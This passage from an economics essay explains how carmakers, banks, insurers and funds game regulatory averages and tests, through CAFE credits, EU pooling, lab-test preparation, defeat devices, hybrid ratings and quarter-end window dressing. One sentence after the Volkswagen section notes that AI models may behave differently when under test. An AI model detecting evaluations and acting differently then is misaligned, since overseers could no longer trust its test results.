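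Ito and Sallee tested this argument with data from a Japanese subsidy introduced in 2009, which went to individual models that beat a fuel economy threshold for their weight. A model could qualify by using less fuel, by gaining enough weight to face a lower threshold, or both. They estimated the cost of each change from the choices carmakers made, then used those costs to simulate three policies. Weight-based targets were more efficient than a single standard without trading, although the extra weight cancelled part of the benefit. They were a poor substitute for a single standard with trading, because weight only roughly predicts a company's costs, while companies that trade credits can act on their actual costs.

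Safety was another reason. The National Research Council found in 2002 that carmakers had made cars smaller and lighter in the late 1970s and early 1980s, partly because of CAFE, and that this probably led to 1,300 to 2,600 additional deaths in 1993 alone. Two members of its committee disagreed. A footprint target removes the reward for shrinking a car but still rewards making it lighter at the same size, for instance by using aluminum. A weight target rewards this much less, because a car that loses 100 kg also gets a stricter target.

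This protection requires the regulator to give up control of the average. A footprint rule fixes a target for each vehicle size, but the fleet's required average depends on which sizes people buy, so figures such as 34.9 or 50.4 mpg are projections. If buyers choose bigger vehicles than NHTSA expects, the requirement falls and every carmaker can still comply.

### Flexible-fuel and electric-car credits

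The flex-fuel credit shows how cheap a favorable calculation can be. For flex-fuel vehicles, CAFE assumed that owners used the ethanol blend for half of their driving, and it counted a gallon of the blend as only 0.15 gallons of fuel. Take a vehicle that gets 25 mpg on gasoline and 15 mpg on the blend. Its official figure was

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{0.5}{25} + \dfrac{0.5}{15/0.15}} = 40 \text{ mpg}$$

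Most owners filled up with ordinary gasoline and got 25.

*Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (Anderson and Sallee, 2011) used this credit to work out how much it costs carmakers to meet the standard, which they normally keep to themselves. Making a vehicle able to run on ethanol cost roughly $100 to $200. To raise its average from 27 to 28 mpg, a company needs to cut its fleet's average fuel use by 0.13 gallons per 100 miles. Each conversion lowers a vehicle's official fuel use from 4 gallons per 100 miles to 2.5, so the company needs to convert about 9% of its vehicles. Spread over the whole fleet, that costs $9 to $18 per vehicle.

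Congress capped the credit, at 1.2 mpg for most of the program's life. A company that was using the credit but hadn't reached the cap could raise its average further by converting more vehicles or by engineering that improved fuel economy. It would have chosen whichever was cheaper, so the two should have cost about the same at the margin. Anderson and Sallee therefore used the cost of conversion to estimate that tightening the standard by 1 mpg would have cost carmakers only $9 to $27 per vehicle, compared with a fine of $55 per vehicle for missing it by the same amount.

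The estimate is for a small change in the standard while the loophole was open. A much stricter standard, or one without the credit, would have cost more. But the estimate suggests that these companies were under little pressure to redesign their cars, partly because of the loophole.

The electric-car incentives worked in a similar way. Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek derived a formula for the additional emissions the rules allow when a company sells an alternative-fuel vehicle in place of a conventional one. The increase ranged from zero to 60 tons of carbon dioxide per vehicle, or up to 7,000 gallons of gasoline, depending on the model and year. Using official sales projections for 2012 to 2025, they estimated a total of 3 to 8 billion extra gallons. The largest share came from flex-fuel credits, which expired before most of the electric cars went on sale, so the total overstates the effect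 of the electric-car incentives alone.

### Other states and older cars

A fleet average can also let carmakers offset gains in one place or group of cars by doing worse elsewhere. In simulations by Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, the national average offset about 70% of what 14 states would have gained from a stricter limit. This scenario was never fully tested, because in 2009 the federal government and California agreed to align their standards, and California accepted compliance with the federal rule as compliance with its own.

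The offset disappears when the national limit is too weak to constrain carmakers, so in this respect that is the best time for states to act alone. However, the Trump administration has also struck down the waivers that let California set its own limits, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026).

CAFE also loses some of its fuel savings to older cars, because it covers only new vehicles. When it makes new SUVs and pickups more expensive, used ones become more valuable, and owners repair them instead of scrapping them. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured how gasoline prices affected the values of different used cars, and how those values affected scrapping. When used cars' values rose by 1%, owners scrapped 0.7% fewer of them. In a model of fuel economy standards, this effect cancelled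 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings.

The current administration uses the same mechanism to argue that looser standards will improve safety. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* predicts that they will save 1,900 lives and prevent more than 300,000 serious injuries by encouraging people to buy new cars.

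### Pools and longer windows in Europe

The European Union lets carmakers form a pool, and regulators then calculate one average for the whole pool. Suppose one company sells 900,000 cars that average 104 g/km and another sells 100,000 electric cars. Together they average 93.6 g/km, which was the EU-wide target for 2025. The fine is €95 per car sold for each g/km over the target, so the first company would owe about €890 million if it had to meet 93.6 alone. It should be willing to pay the electric carmaker up to that amount to pool with it.

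Fiat Chrysler made such a deal with Tesla in 2019. For 2025, Tesla agreed to pool with Stellantis (Fiat Chrysler's successor), Toyota, Ford, Mazda and Subaru, while Mercedes-Benz pooled with Volvo Cars and Polestar. Like American credit trading, pooling rewards companies that beat the target and keeps down the cost for those that don't. It also lets a company meet its target for years without selling many electric cars itself.

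Carmakers also pushed for more time. Luca de Meo, then Renault's chief executive, warned in 2024 that the industry could face €15 billion in fines. The following year the EU changed the rule so that each carmaker must meet its target on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027 instead of in every year. A longer averaging window rewards delay. It also weakens the market for pooling, because a company that is behind can wait to see how its own electric models sell before it pays a rival.

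The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would loosen the rules for later years. By 2035, new cars would have to emit 90% less than in 2021, instead of 100% less, and carmakers would make up the rest with credits for low-carbon steel and renewable fuels. The European Parliament's environment committee has backed another three-year window, for 2029 to 2031. If that becomes law, carmakers will have received two such windows within seven years and could reasonably expect a third if they fall behind again.

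### What remains of the American rules

The rule that NHTSA signed on September 25, 2026 requires fuel economy increases of up to 1% a year, NPR reports, which is much less than its predecessor required. The Biden administration had raised the standards by 8% a year for model years 2024 and 2025, 10% for 2026 and 2% a year after that, according to KSL's *US finalizes new lower fuel economy standards in boost for gas-powered vehicles*. NHTSA projects 34.9 mpg for 2031, compared with an average of about 30.1 mpg in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026).

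The government expects the average new car to cost $1,300 less. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, cites $1,600 in additional gasoline spending, a figure Roll Call traces to NHTSA's own analysis. The rule formally applies from model year 2022, but companies have already sold most of those cars, so it will mainly affect vehicles from model year 2028.

Part of the drop from 50.4 to 34.9 mpg comes from a change in how NHTSA sets the standard. In June 2025 NHTSA (2025) interpreted the law as forbidding it to consider electric cars, plug-in hybrids' electric driving or credit trading when setting standards. It therefore based its proposal on gasoline and diesel vehicles, including ordinary hybrids. But electric cars still count when NHTSA checks whether a company has complied, so the standard is easier to meet for companies that sell them. Suppose the standard is 35 mpg and 10%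 of a company's sales are electric cars with an official rating of 100 mpg. Its gasoline cars then need to average only 32.6 mpg.

The December 2025 proposal would have stopped vehicles from qualifying as light trucks because of folding or removable seats. S&P Global expected this to turn minivans and most three-row crossovers into cars, unless they qualified in another way. The proposal also made the off-road test stricter. The final rule changes the definition and will move some light trucks into the car category (Cuccio, 2026, *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule*). This reverses the shift shown in the earlier table. When crossovers go back to being cars, both averages fall without any change in fuel use, so the standards before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

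The proposed rule would have ended credit trading. NHTSA's summary of the final rule mentions changes to "vehicle classification and other compliance pathways" but does not name trading. If trading does end, Ito and Sallee's results imply that footprint targets will matter more, because companies will have lost the better way to even out their costs.

Neither change matters much to carmakers for now, because Congress has repealed the fines. In the earlier algebra, $\lambda$ is close to zero, so a company gains almost nothing by reclassifying a crossover, stretching a sedan or buying a credit. If a later Congress restored the fines, this could change faster than carmakers can adapt. The trade group Auto Innovators told NHTSA in February 2026 that production for model year 2028 could begin as early as January 2, 2027, which would leave no time to redesign vehicles even if the rule came out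 by October. Law360 reports that environmental groups are preparing to challenge the rule in court.

### How much cars actually improved

Despite the gaming, the standards saved a great deal of fuel. The National Research Council estimated in 2002 that Americans would have been using about 2.8 million more barrels of gasoline a day if fuel economy hadn't improved since the 1970s, equal to about 14% of the country's oil consumption. It attributed part of the improvement to high fuel prices, especially at first. CAFE's contribution was clearest after prices began to fall in the early 1980s, when it kept fuel economy from falling too.

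Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, used data on cars sold between 1980 and 2006 to estimate how much fuel economy a carmaker had to give up for more weight or power in each year. If weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60%. It actually rose by about 15%, while average horsepower doubled and weight increased by a quarter. The standards barely moved for most of those years, so carmakers used better technology to sell faster and heavier vehicles.

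Fuel economy rose when the standards tightened again. The EPA estimates that the average new vehicle went from 19.3 mpg in 2004 to 27.1 mpg in 2023, even though buyers kept moving from sedans to SUVs. Higher gasoline prices early in that period and cheaper batteries toward the end also helped.

In Europe, average official emissions from new cars fell by 12% in 2020, when a stricter target began to apply, and the share of electric and plug-in hybrid cars tripled to 11%. Regulators wanted this change in the mix of cars sold. Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, found that carmakers had met the previous European target by adding fuel-saving technology and finding ways to get better results in the official test, while hardly changing their relative prices or the kinds of cars they sold.

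## What happens when the test result and real use come apart?

A carmaker's official average is based on laboratory tests. A driver runs a car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds while the laboratory collects the exhaust, which it uses to calculate fuel use and carbon dioxide per kilometer. The result applies to every car of that type the company sells. Regulators average the results by sales and, in the EU, adjust for the cars' weight.

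### Preparing a car for the test

The EU tested cars with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) until it began switching to a new test in 2017. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) reports that the NEDC's rules didn't expressly forbid carmakers from modifying the test car. Carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off side mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflated the tires. They could also tune the engine to run efficiently at the test's particular speeds and accelerations, and the air conditioning stayed off. Outside companies ran the tests, but carmakers paid them, so the testers had little reason to object. American rules were much more explicit about the car and the procedure.

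Removing a test car's mirrors and taping its seams doesn't help customers, who drive with the mirrors on and the seams untaped. It is also cheap, because a roll of tape improves the official figure for 100,000 cars, whereas a better transmission adds to the cost of each one.

### What European carmakers did after 2007

In 2007 the EU announced an average emissions limit of 130 g/km for new cars, which took full effect in 2015. In the seven countries Reynaert studied, average official emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011, from 147 to 126 g/km. Carmakers could have achieved this by selling more of their cleaner models, making cars smaller, adding better technology or improving only the test result.

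To separate these, Reynaert estimated how a car's official emissions depend on its weight, size and power:

$$\log e_{jy} = \zeta_y + \eta \log x_{jy} + \varepsilon_{jy}$$

Here $e_{jy}$ is the emissions of car $j$ in year $y$, $x_{jy}$ is its characteristics, $\eta$ measures how much they affect emissions, and $\varepsilon_{jy}$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. $\zeta_y$ measures how much cleaner a car of the same weight, size and power became from year to year. Changes in $x_{jy}$ would explain the fall in emissions if companies had shifted to smaller cars, and changes in $\zeta_y$ would explain it if they had improved their engines or their test results.

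The predicted average was 152 g/km in 2007. With $\zeta$ fixed at its 2007 level, it was still 152 in 2011, but it fell to 130 when $\zeta$ could change. (These figures include the rule's weight adjustment, so they differ from the 147 and 126 above.) Changes in the sales mix and downsizing therefore explained none of the fall, although cars might have grown more without the rule.

That leaves technology and gaming, which look the same in official data. To separate them, Reynaert repeated the estimate with on-road fuel consumption for a smaller set of cars. After 2007, official emissions for comparable cars fell about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before, but emissions on the road fell only about 0.7 points faster. So roughly 30% of the faster fall in official emissions came from technology and 70% from gaming.

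The weight-based target may have helped push carmakers in this direction. Fiat sold mostly small cars and would have met a flat limit of 130 g/km without changing anything. The weight adjustment put many of those cars above the target, so Fiat had few models it could sell more of to lower its average. In Reynaert's simulations, when carmakers could comply only by changing their sales mix, the average shadow price was about three times as high under the weight-based target as under a flat one.

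Reynaert also estimates that the standard cut real emissions by about 5%, compared with 12.6% in the same simulation without gaming. On that basis, gaming removed about 60% of the policy's effect. The target was an 18% cut, but comparing the 5% with that target slightly overstates the shortfall, because the 5% excludes a 6% improvement that Reynaert assumes would have happened anyway.

National governments were supposed to police the tests. A European Parliament report cited by Reynaert found that France, Germany and Italy, which all have large car industries, had evidence that emission controls were not working as intended on the road but did not investigate.

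### Two hundred thousand drivers and their fuel cards

The best evidence on the measurement gap comes from Dutch company cars. Their drivers paid for fuel with a card and typed in the odometer reading each time, so Reynaert and Sallee could divide the liters bought by the distance since the last fill-up. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million transactions by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. They defined the gap as

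$$\frac{\text{fuel use on the road} - \text{official fuel use}}{\text{official fuel use}}$$

so a car with an official rating of 5 liters per 100 km that really uses 6 has a gap of 20%.

The average gap between official and on-road fuel consumption was around 12% for the oldest models in the data and almost 55% for models launched in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 liters per 100 km for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models. On-road consumption fell only from 6.5 liters for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false. They see this as a case of Goodhart's Law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

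The original 12% gap isn't good evidence of gaming, because no laboratory test matches everyone's driving and company-car drivers may drive differently from other people. The gap's growth is harder to explain without gaming. The researchers compared cars from different years driven in the same month, compared engines within the same model and allowed for how far each person drove. The gap still grew by 34 to 46 percentage points, depending on the method. They call this evidence suggestive because they couldn't observe the test preparation, but they know of no plausible alternative explanation.

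The gap widened at every large carmaker, and about equally across models. One would expect this under a fleet average, because a gram off any car's official result lowers the average by the same amount.

Car taxes were another cause, besides the fleet average. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands began to tie them to official emissions between 2008 and 2010. A tax based on each car's rating also gives carmakers a reason to seek flattering test results, so a regulator can't solve this problem by replacing the average with a per-unit rule alone.

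### Volkswagen and the defeat device

Reynaert's 70% covers anything that improved the official result without improving the car on the road, whether or not it was legal. Volkswagen's diesel software was clearly illegal. It detected when a car was being tested and ran the pollution controls fully only then, so the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. The EPA accused the company in 2015 of installing a "defeat device," and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. The case concerned limits on nitrogen oxides, not the carbon dioxide average, but European laboratories measured both in the same test. An engine tuned to the test's speeds doesn't detect the test, and it runs just as efficiently when an ordinary driver drives at those speeds. The difference between detecting a test and being tuned to it also matters for AI models that behave differently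 under test.

### Why buyers may gain from a misleading label

Without a fuel economy rule, misleading fuel ratings hurt car buyers. Suppose someone pays €500 more for a car because its label lists €800 in fuel savings, but the real saving is €300. The buyer has lost €200 by choosing the wrong car. Carmakers can also charge more for cars that people wrongly believe are efficient.

A binding standard also has an effect in the other direction. In the earlier example, if the company gets a 120 g/km car to test at 110, the car's implicit tax halves, and competition pushes the company to pass some of the saving on to buyers. The shadow price also falls, because the whole fleet is now closer to the limit.

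Reynaert and Sallee estimated the size of these effects with a model of the Dutch car market in 2007. They assumed that official fuel use came out 5% too low and that buyers believed it completely. The table shows the effect of gaming on the average household, compared with honest test results:

| | Loss from choosing the wrong car | Effect of prices and car design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | −€17 | −€7 | −€24 |
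| 5% cut required, which honest firms meet by changing what they sell | −€17 | +€232 | +€215 |
| 5% cut required, which honest firms meet with cheap technology | −€17 | −€358 | −€375 |

In the second row, buyers gain because honest compliance would have raised the median car price by €1,860. In the third row, they lose because gaming deprives them of technology that would save them more in fuel than it adds to the price. Whether gaming helps buyers therefore depends on whether carmakers leave cheap fuel savings unused, which energy economists have long disputed. When Reynaert and Sallee instead assumed that the technology cost at least as much as buyers would pay for it, buyers gained €73 to €126 from gaming.

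These figures leave out the effects on the climate, which were the reason for the rule. In the second row, gaming raises average emissions per car by 6% and car sales by almost 5%, compared with honest compliance. Reynaert and Sallee put the cost of the missing emission cuts across Europe at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014.

A regulator who knows about the gap between test results and real use can tighten the standard to compensate. But a tighter standard makes gaming the test more valuable, so the gap may grow again. A fuel tax avoids much of this problem because a better test result doesn't by itself reduce the fuel a driver has to buy.

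Competition also makes it expensive to stay honest. In the model, a company that stayed honest while all its rivals gamed the test lost 10% of its profits without a standard and 16% with one. A company that gamed the test alone gained 20% without a standard and 38% with one. These figures exclude legal penalties, and regulators would find it easier to punish one cheating company than an entire industry.

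### How plug-in hybrids get their ratings

For a plug-in hybrid, the official figure depends on a guess about the owner. The laboratory tests the car with a charged battery, then again with the battery empty, and regulators weight the two results by the utility factor, $U$, the assumed electric share described earlier:

$$e_{\text{official}} = U\,e_{\text{battery}} + (1-U)\,e_{\text{engine}}$$

Regulators assume that a plug-in hybrid with a longer electric range does a larger share of its driving on electricity. If a car emits 160 g/km on its engine and nothing on its battery, and regulators assume that 85% of its driving is electric, its official figure is 24 g/km. If its owner rarely charges it and drives only 10% of the distance on electricity, it actually emits 144 g/km.

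Those numbers are close to the European averages. In September 2026, the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analyzed European Environment Agency data from 220,000 plug-in hybrids. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* found that cars registered in 2024 emitted 145 g/km on the road, compared with an official figure of 24. For cars registered the year before, the figures were 138 and 28. Gasoline and diesel cars averaged 169 g/km on the road, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less. An earlier T&E report found that real emissions were 3.5 times the official figure for cars registered in 2021.

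T&E campaigns for a faster switch to electric cars, but other researchers have found similar gaps. *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2025), by the German research group Öko-Institut, cites data from about a million plug-in hybrids whose emissions were three to five times their official values.

A plug-in hybrid rated at 24 g/km is almost 70 g/km below the EU-wide target of 93.6 g/km, so it can offset dirtier cars. If regulators counted its on-road emissions of 145 g/km, it would be 51 g/km over the target, and the company would have to offset the hybrid itself. For every 10% of sales that such cars make up, the official fleet average is about 12 g/km lower than it would be using on-road emissions. Plug-in hybrids made up 9.8% of new EU cars in the first half of 2026.

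The EU began lowering the assumed electric share in 2025, so the gap should be smaller for newer models. A further cut was due on November 29, 2026, but the Commission now wants to postpone it. In a March letter, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), European carmakers and suppliers had asked the Commission's president to stop the cut. Carmakers also wanted five-year averaging for the 2030 target, according to a leaked industry paper described in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

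The Commission proposed the freeze one day before the cut was due and limited it to plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and a committee of national representatives is due to vote on December 8 (LeRaffl, *Good on Paper*, 2026).

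The Commission argues that the freeze gives carmakers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and rewards models with a longer range. A bigger battery allows more electric driving only if the owner charges it. Between 2023 and 2024, official emissions from plug-in hybrids fell by 15% while their emissions on the road rose by 5%, which suggests that better ratings may not change how people drive. These figures cover plug-in hybrids of all ranges, so the longest-range models may do better.

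### When carmakers want a high reading

So far, carmakers have wanted low test results. They want a high one when regulators use it as the starting point for a future target. If the rule requires a cut of $r$ from a baseline of $B$, the target is

$$T = (1-r)B$$

and each extra gram in the baseline loosens the target by $1-r$ grams. The EU's 2025 target of 93.6 g/km is 15% below a 2021 baseline of about 110. If carmakers had made that baseline 5% too high, the target would have been 98.3. The difference of 4.7 grams is worth about €445 per car to a company that would otherwise pay the fine. The benefit shrinks as the required cut gets deeper. With a 90% cut, an extra gram in the baseline loosens the target by only a tenth of a gram.

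When the EU changed its vehicle test, carmakers stood to gain from a low result on the old test and a high one on the new test. In 2017 the EU introduced the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which the European Commission describes as designed to represent real driving better than the old test, the NEDC. Regulators judged compliance by NEDC figures until 2020. They then used the ratio between each carmaker's WLTP and NEDC results to convert its target to the new scale, so a higher WLTP result relative to the NEDC result produced a looser target.

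In 2018 the Commission warned of signs of this in early WLTP data. Carmakers were declaring higher emissions than their own tests had measured, and some had tested cars with a run-down battery or had switched off the system that stops the engine at red lights. The EU responded by calculating the baseline from measured values instead of declared ones. This stops a company from raising the baseline by declaring a higher number, but a run-down battery raises the measured value too, so regulators also need strict rules for preparing the car.

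A high emissions reading makes a car look less efficient to buyers and can raise the tax on it in countries that tax emissions. These drawbacks limit how high a company will push the reading, but they affect the cars it sells now, while a looser target can help it for years.

### Fuel meters in every new car

Since 2021, the EU has required new cars to carry a device that records fuel use and distance traveled. In plug-in hybrids, it also records electric driving and charging. A gasoline car that has burned 600 liters over 10,000 km has emitted about 140 g of CO2 per km, regardless of its laboratory result or whether the test car's seams were taped over.

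The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2024) contains aggregated data from the meters, which show that gasoline and diesel cars registered in 2021 used roughly a fifth more fuel than their official figures. Reynaert and Sallee found a much larger gap, almost 55%, for 2014 models among Dutch company cars. The new test probably helped, although those cars aren't directly comparable with the whole European fleet. The data have since grown quickly, and the ICCT, a research organization that studies vehicle emissions, has analyzed readings from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023.

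A carmaker's fleet average still depends on the laboratory results, so high fuel use recorded by a car's meter doesn't lead to a fine. National authorities must test cars already on the road to check that their official WLTP values are correct. Those checks can catch a company that sent in an unusually good test car, but not a wrong assumption about how often people charge their cars.

Carmakers can reasonably object that they don't control how customers drive. With hundreds of thousands of cars, fast and slow drivers mostly cancel out, but a company that sells sports cars or supplies company fleets would still do worse for reasons other than its engineering. Regulators could allow for this by using the meters to correct the official figures for a whole class of cars instead of judging each company by its customers. The Commission says it will do something similar for plug-in hybrids from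 2030, regularly updating the utility factors from data on real driving.

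## Do banks, schools and hospitals respond to averages in the same way?

People who run banks, schools and hospitals look for the easiest way to improve an official average, much as carmakers do. The easiest way depends on what they control. A surgeon can keep a very sick patient out of the average by declining to operate, while a carmaker usually has to count every car it sells. An average can also be harder to game than a check on a single day, as it was in one banking case.

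### How a pool of mortgages can average 620

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from the repayments on a pool of home loans. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors judged a pool partly by its borrowers' average FICO score, a credit score that runs from 300 to 850 and is higher for people who have repaid their debts on time.

Suppose that 3% of borrowers with a score of 740 default, along with 12% of those at 620 and 40% of those at 500. These figures are invented, but real default rates also climb more steeply as scores fall. Three pools of 100 equal loans can then have the same average:

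| Borrowers' scores | Average score | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at 620 | 620 | 12 |
| 20 at 500, 60 at 620, 20 at 740 | 620 | 15.8 |
| 50 at 500, 50 at 740 | 620 | 21.5 |

A borrower scoring 740 and one scoring 500 average 620, but together they carry more default risk than two borrowers at 620. Replacing 100 borrowers at 620 with 100 at 740 prevents 9 defaults, while replacing them with 100 at 500 adds 28. Jensen's inequality applies here, as it did with the toxic gas.

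The difference can determine who loses money. Issuers divide these securities into layers, and the lowest layers take the first losses. If investors recover half of each defaulted loan, the first pool loses 6% of its value and the last loses almost 11%. If the lower layers can absorb a loss of 8%, investors in the top layer lose nothing in the first pool but lose money in the last.

The average also depends on how it is weighted. If the borrowers at 500 have $400,000 loans and the borrowers at 740 have $100,000 loans, the average score across borrowers is still 620, but the average weighted by loan size is 548.

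The evidence that issuers mixed credit scores on purpose is weaker than the arithmetic showing that mixing could work. Michael Lewis made the claim famous in *The Big Short* (2010). In his account, rating agencies looked at a pool's average score, and issuers raised it by including borrowers whose scores were high only because they had hardly ever borrowed. Lewis relied heavily on investors who had bet against these securities and had studied the pools closely, but hadn't put them together. Standard & Poor's, one of the two largest rating agencies, also had a model that used data on each loan, so its analysts didn't have to rely on the average.

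A US Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, gives other reasons for the bad ratings: the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models, and too few staff and resources. It adds that federal rules barred some institutions from buying securities rated below investment grade, which made high ratings valuable to everyone involved. An agency with these problems could overrate a pool even if it knew every borrower's score.

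Academic work on credit scores has focused more on a cutoff for individual loans, the score of 620 that many lenders treated as a dividing line. Keys, Mukherjee and Vig argued that loans just above 620 were easier to sell to investors, so lenders checked those borrowers less carefully. Bubb and Kaufman dispute this in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*. They found jumps at cutoff scores even among loans made in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had collapsed, which suggests that lenders used the cutoffs for their own screening. Neither side's evidence is about pool averages, so it doesn't show how often issuers combined very low and very high scores to reach a particular average.

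### Riskier bonds with the same rating

Insurers' choice of bonds is better documented. American regulators require insurers to hold capital, their own money that can absorb losses, against the bonds they own. The regulators sort bonds into broad categories by credit rating and set one capital charge for each.

Suppose the capital charge in one category is $1 for every $100 of bonds. An insurer can buy $100 million of bonds that pay 4% a year or $100 million of riskier bonds in the same category that pay 5%. Either purchase requires $1 million of capital, but the riskier bonds pay an extra $1 million a year. The charge may be right for the average bond in the category, but the insurer can choose bonds that are riskier than average.

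The insurer only has to pick a bond and doesn't change its category, unlike a carmaker that reclassifies a crossover as a truck. Ratings also change slowly. If a company's prospects worsen, traders may demand a higher yield on its bonds months before an agency lowers the rating. During those months, an insurer can buy the bonds at the higher yield and still face the old capital charge.

*Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (Becker and Ivashina, 2015) found that insurers prefer highly rated bonds overall, as the rules intend, but lean toward higher-yielding ones within each rating. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, also cost more for those bonds, which suggests that traders saw them as riskier. The pattern held for newly issued bonds and those already trading, and it remained after Becker and Ivashina accounted for how easy a bond was to sell, how sensitive its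 price was to interest rates and which company had issued it.

The behavior was strongest during economic expansions and at insurers with poor corporate governance. It was also stronger where the capital requirement was more binding, which is where insurers would gain most from having it relaxed. Becker and Ivashina found that the bonds insurers bought were more volatile and more exposed to market-wide swings than other bonds, but didn't outperform them.

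CFA Institute's *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (2016), a summary of the research, reports that the insurers most inclined to reach for yield had the largest share-price falls during the financial crisis. This is a correlation, and other mistakes by badly run insurers may have contributed to the falls. The summary also reports that when insurers reach for yield, the riskier companies within the BBB rating issue more debt than the safer ones. The rule can therefore affect which companies borrow as well as which bonds insurers hold.

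*Bond Pricing Implications*, another paper on these capital rules, predicts that if many insurers want the riskiest bonds in a category, they will bid up the price and earn too little for the risk. Narrower categories would leave insurers less room to favor the riskiest bonds in each one. Since 2021, American life insurers' capital charges have used 20 categories instead of six.

### A one-year note that counts as 30 days

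A money market fund invests in short-term debt, and its customers expect to be able to withdraw their money at any time. American rules limit the weighted average maturity of the fund's investments, but for a note whose interest rate changes with the market, the fund can count the days until the next rate change instead of the days until the borrower repays.

This made sense for interest-rate risk. When market rates rise, a fixed-rate note loses value because it keeps paying the old rate. A floating-rate note starts paying the new rate at its next reset, so a 360-day note that resets every 30 days behaves like a 30-day note in this respect.

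If the borrower on a long floating-rate note gets into trouble, the fund may have to wait most of a year to be repaid, or sell the note at a loss if customers want their money sooner. The average maturity limit hardly restricted this risk, because a fund could hold a lot of long floating-rate debt and still report a short average.

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, added a limit on weighted average life, which ignores rate changes. Write $w_i$ for the share of the fund in investment $i$, $T_i$ for the days until repayment and $r_i$ for the days until the next rate change, or until repayment if the rate is fixed. The two averages are

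$$\text{average maturity} = \sum_i w_i r_i \qquad \text{average life} = \sum_i w_i T_i$$

A fund with half its money in the 360-day floating-rate notes and half in 30-day fixed-rate notes has an average maturity of 30 days but an average life of 195. The SEC limited average life to 120 days, so this fund would have to cut the longer notes to about 27% of its portfolio. The SEC also lowered the limit on average maturity from 90 days to 60, according to the Association for Financial Professionals' *Regulatory Advisory on Money Market Funds*.

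The SEC said the new limit would restrict funds' ability to invest in long-term floating-rate securities. That shows what the old rule allowed, but not how many funds took advantage of it. It also isn't obvious that those funds were gaming the rule. The first average measured interest-rate risk correctly, but it was a mistake to treat it as a measure of overall safety.

The new average still let a fund offset long holdings with short ones. It could hold a third of its portfolio in 360-day notes if the rest were in overnight loans. The SEC therefore tightened limits on individual holdings as well. A fund could no longer buy debt of the second-highest quality with more than 45 days to run, down from 397. It could also put no more than half a percent of its assets into such debt from any one issuer.

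### Why some banks shrink at the end of the quarter

A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total exposure, which is roughly everything it owns or has lent. International rules set a minimum of 3%. Suppose a bank has €30 billion of capital and €1,100 billion of exposures, so its ratio is 2.7%. If regulators look only at the last day of the quarter, the bank can cut its exposures to €1,000 billion for that day, report 3%, and increase them again the next day.

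Repurchase agreements, or repos, make it easy for a bank to shrink its balance sheet before a reporting date, which bankers call window dressing. In a repo, a bank borrows cash by selling a bond and agreeing to buy it back, often the next day. It can then lend the cash out in the same way. If the bank stops renewing these deals, both the borrowing and the lending can disappear from its balance sheet within a day or two.

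Now suppose that regulators average the exposures over all 90 days of the quarter. If the bank cuts €100 billion on the last day only, its average falls by about €1.1 billion and the ratio hardly moves. In general, cutting exposures by $D$ for $k$ days in a period of $T$ days lowers the average by

$$\frac{k}{T}D$$

To report 3%, the bank would have to stay €100 billion smaller for the whole quarter, or €200 billion smaller for half of it, so it really would be less leveraged. Window dressing costs the bank little because it turns away business for only a few days, and averaging removes that advantage.

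Banks do shrink in this way. *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, a study of 36 large euro-area banks, found that they cut the repos on their balance sheets by about 12.5% before quarter-ends and by up to 25% before year-ends. The study attributes the fall to banks wanting less repo funding around reporting dates, rather than to lenders offering less. The European Central Bank also shows year-end declines at 23 large banks between 2014 and 2023, some of more than 20% from the third quarter. Regulators use year-end figures to judge which banks are large enough to need additional capital, which may explain why the declines are larger then.

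In the American market, US banks had to report a daily average as well as a quarter-end figure, while broker-dealers owned by foreign banks reported only at quarter-end. Comparing the two groups helps to isolate the effect of the reporting rule. Crane Data, which covers money market funds, describes research on the foreign-owned dealers by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. From July 2008, a key type of their short-term borrowing fell by about 10% at the end of each quarter and recovered at the start of the next. According to Finadium, a research firm, the study estimated that these dealers used repos to window-dress roughly $170 billion of assets a quarter, while US banks didn't seem to do the same. A general quarter-end lull should have affected both groups. Foreign and American banks differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the difference in their borrowing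 is hard to explain without the reporting rule.

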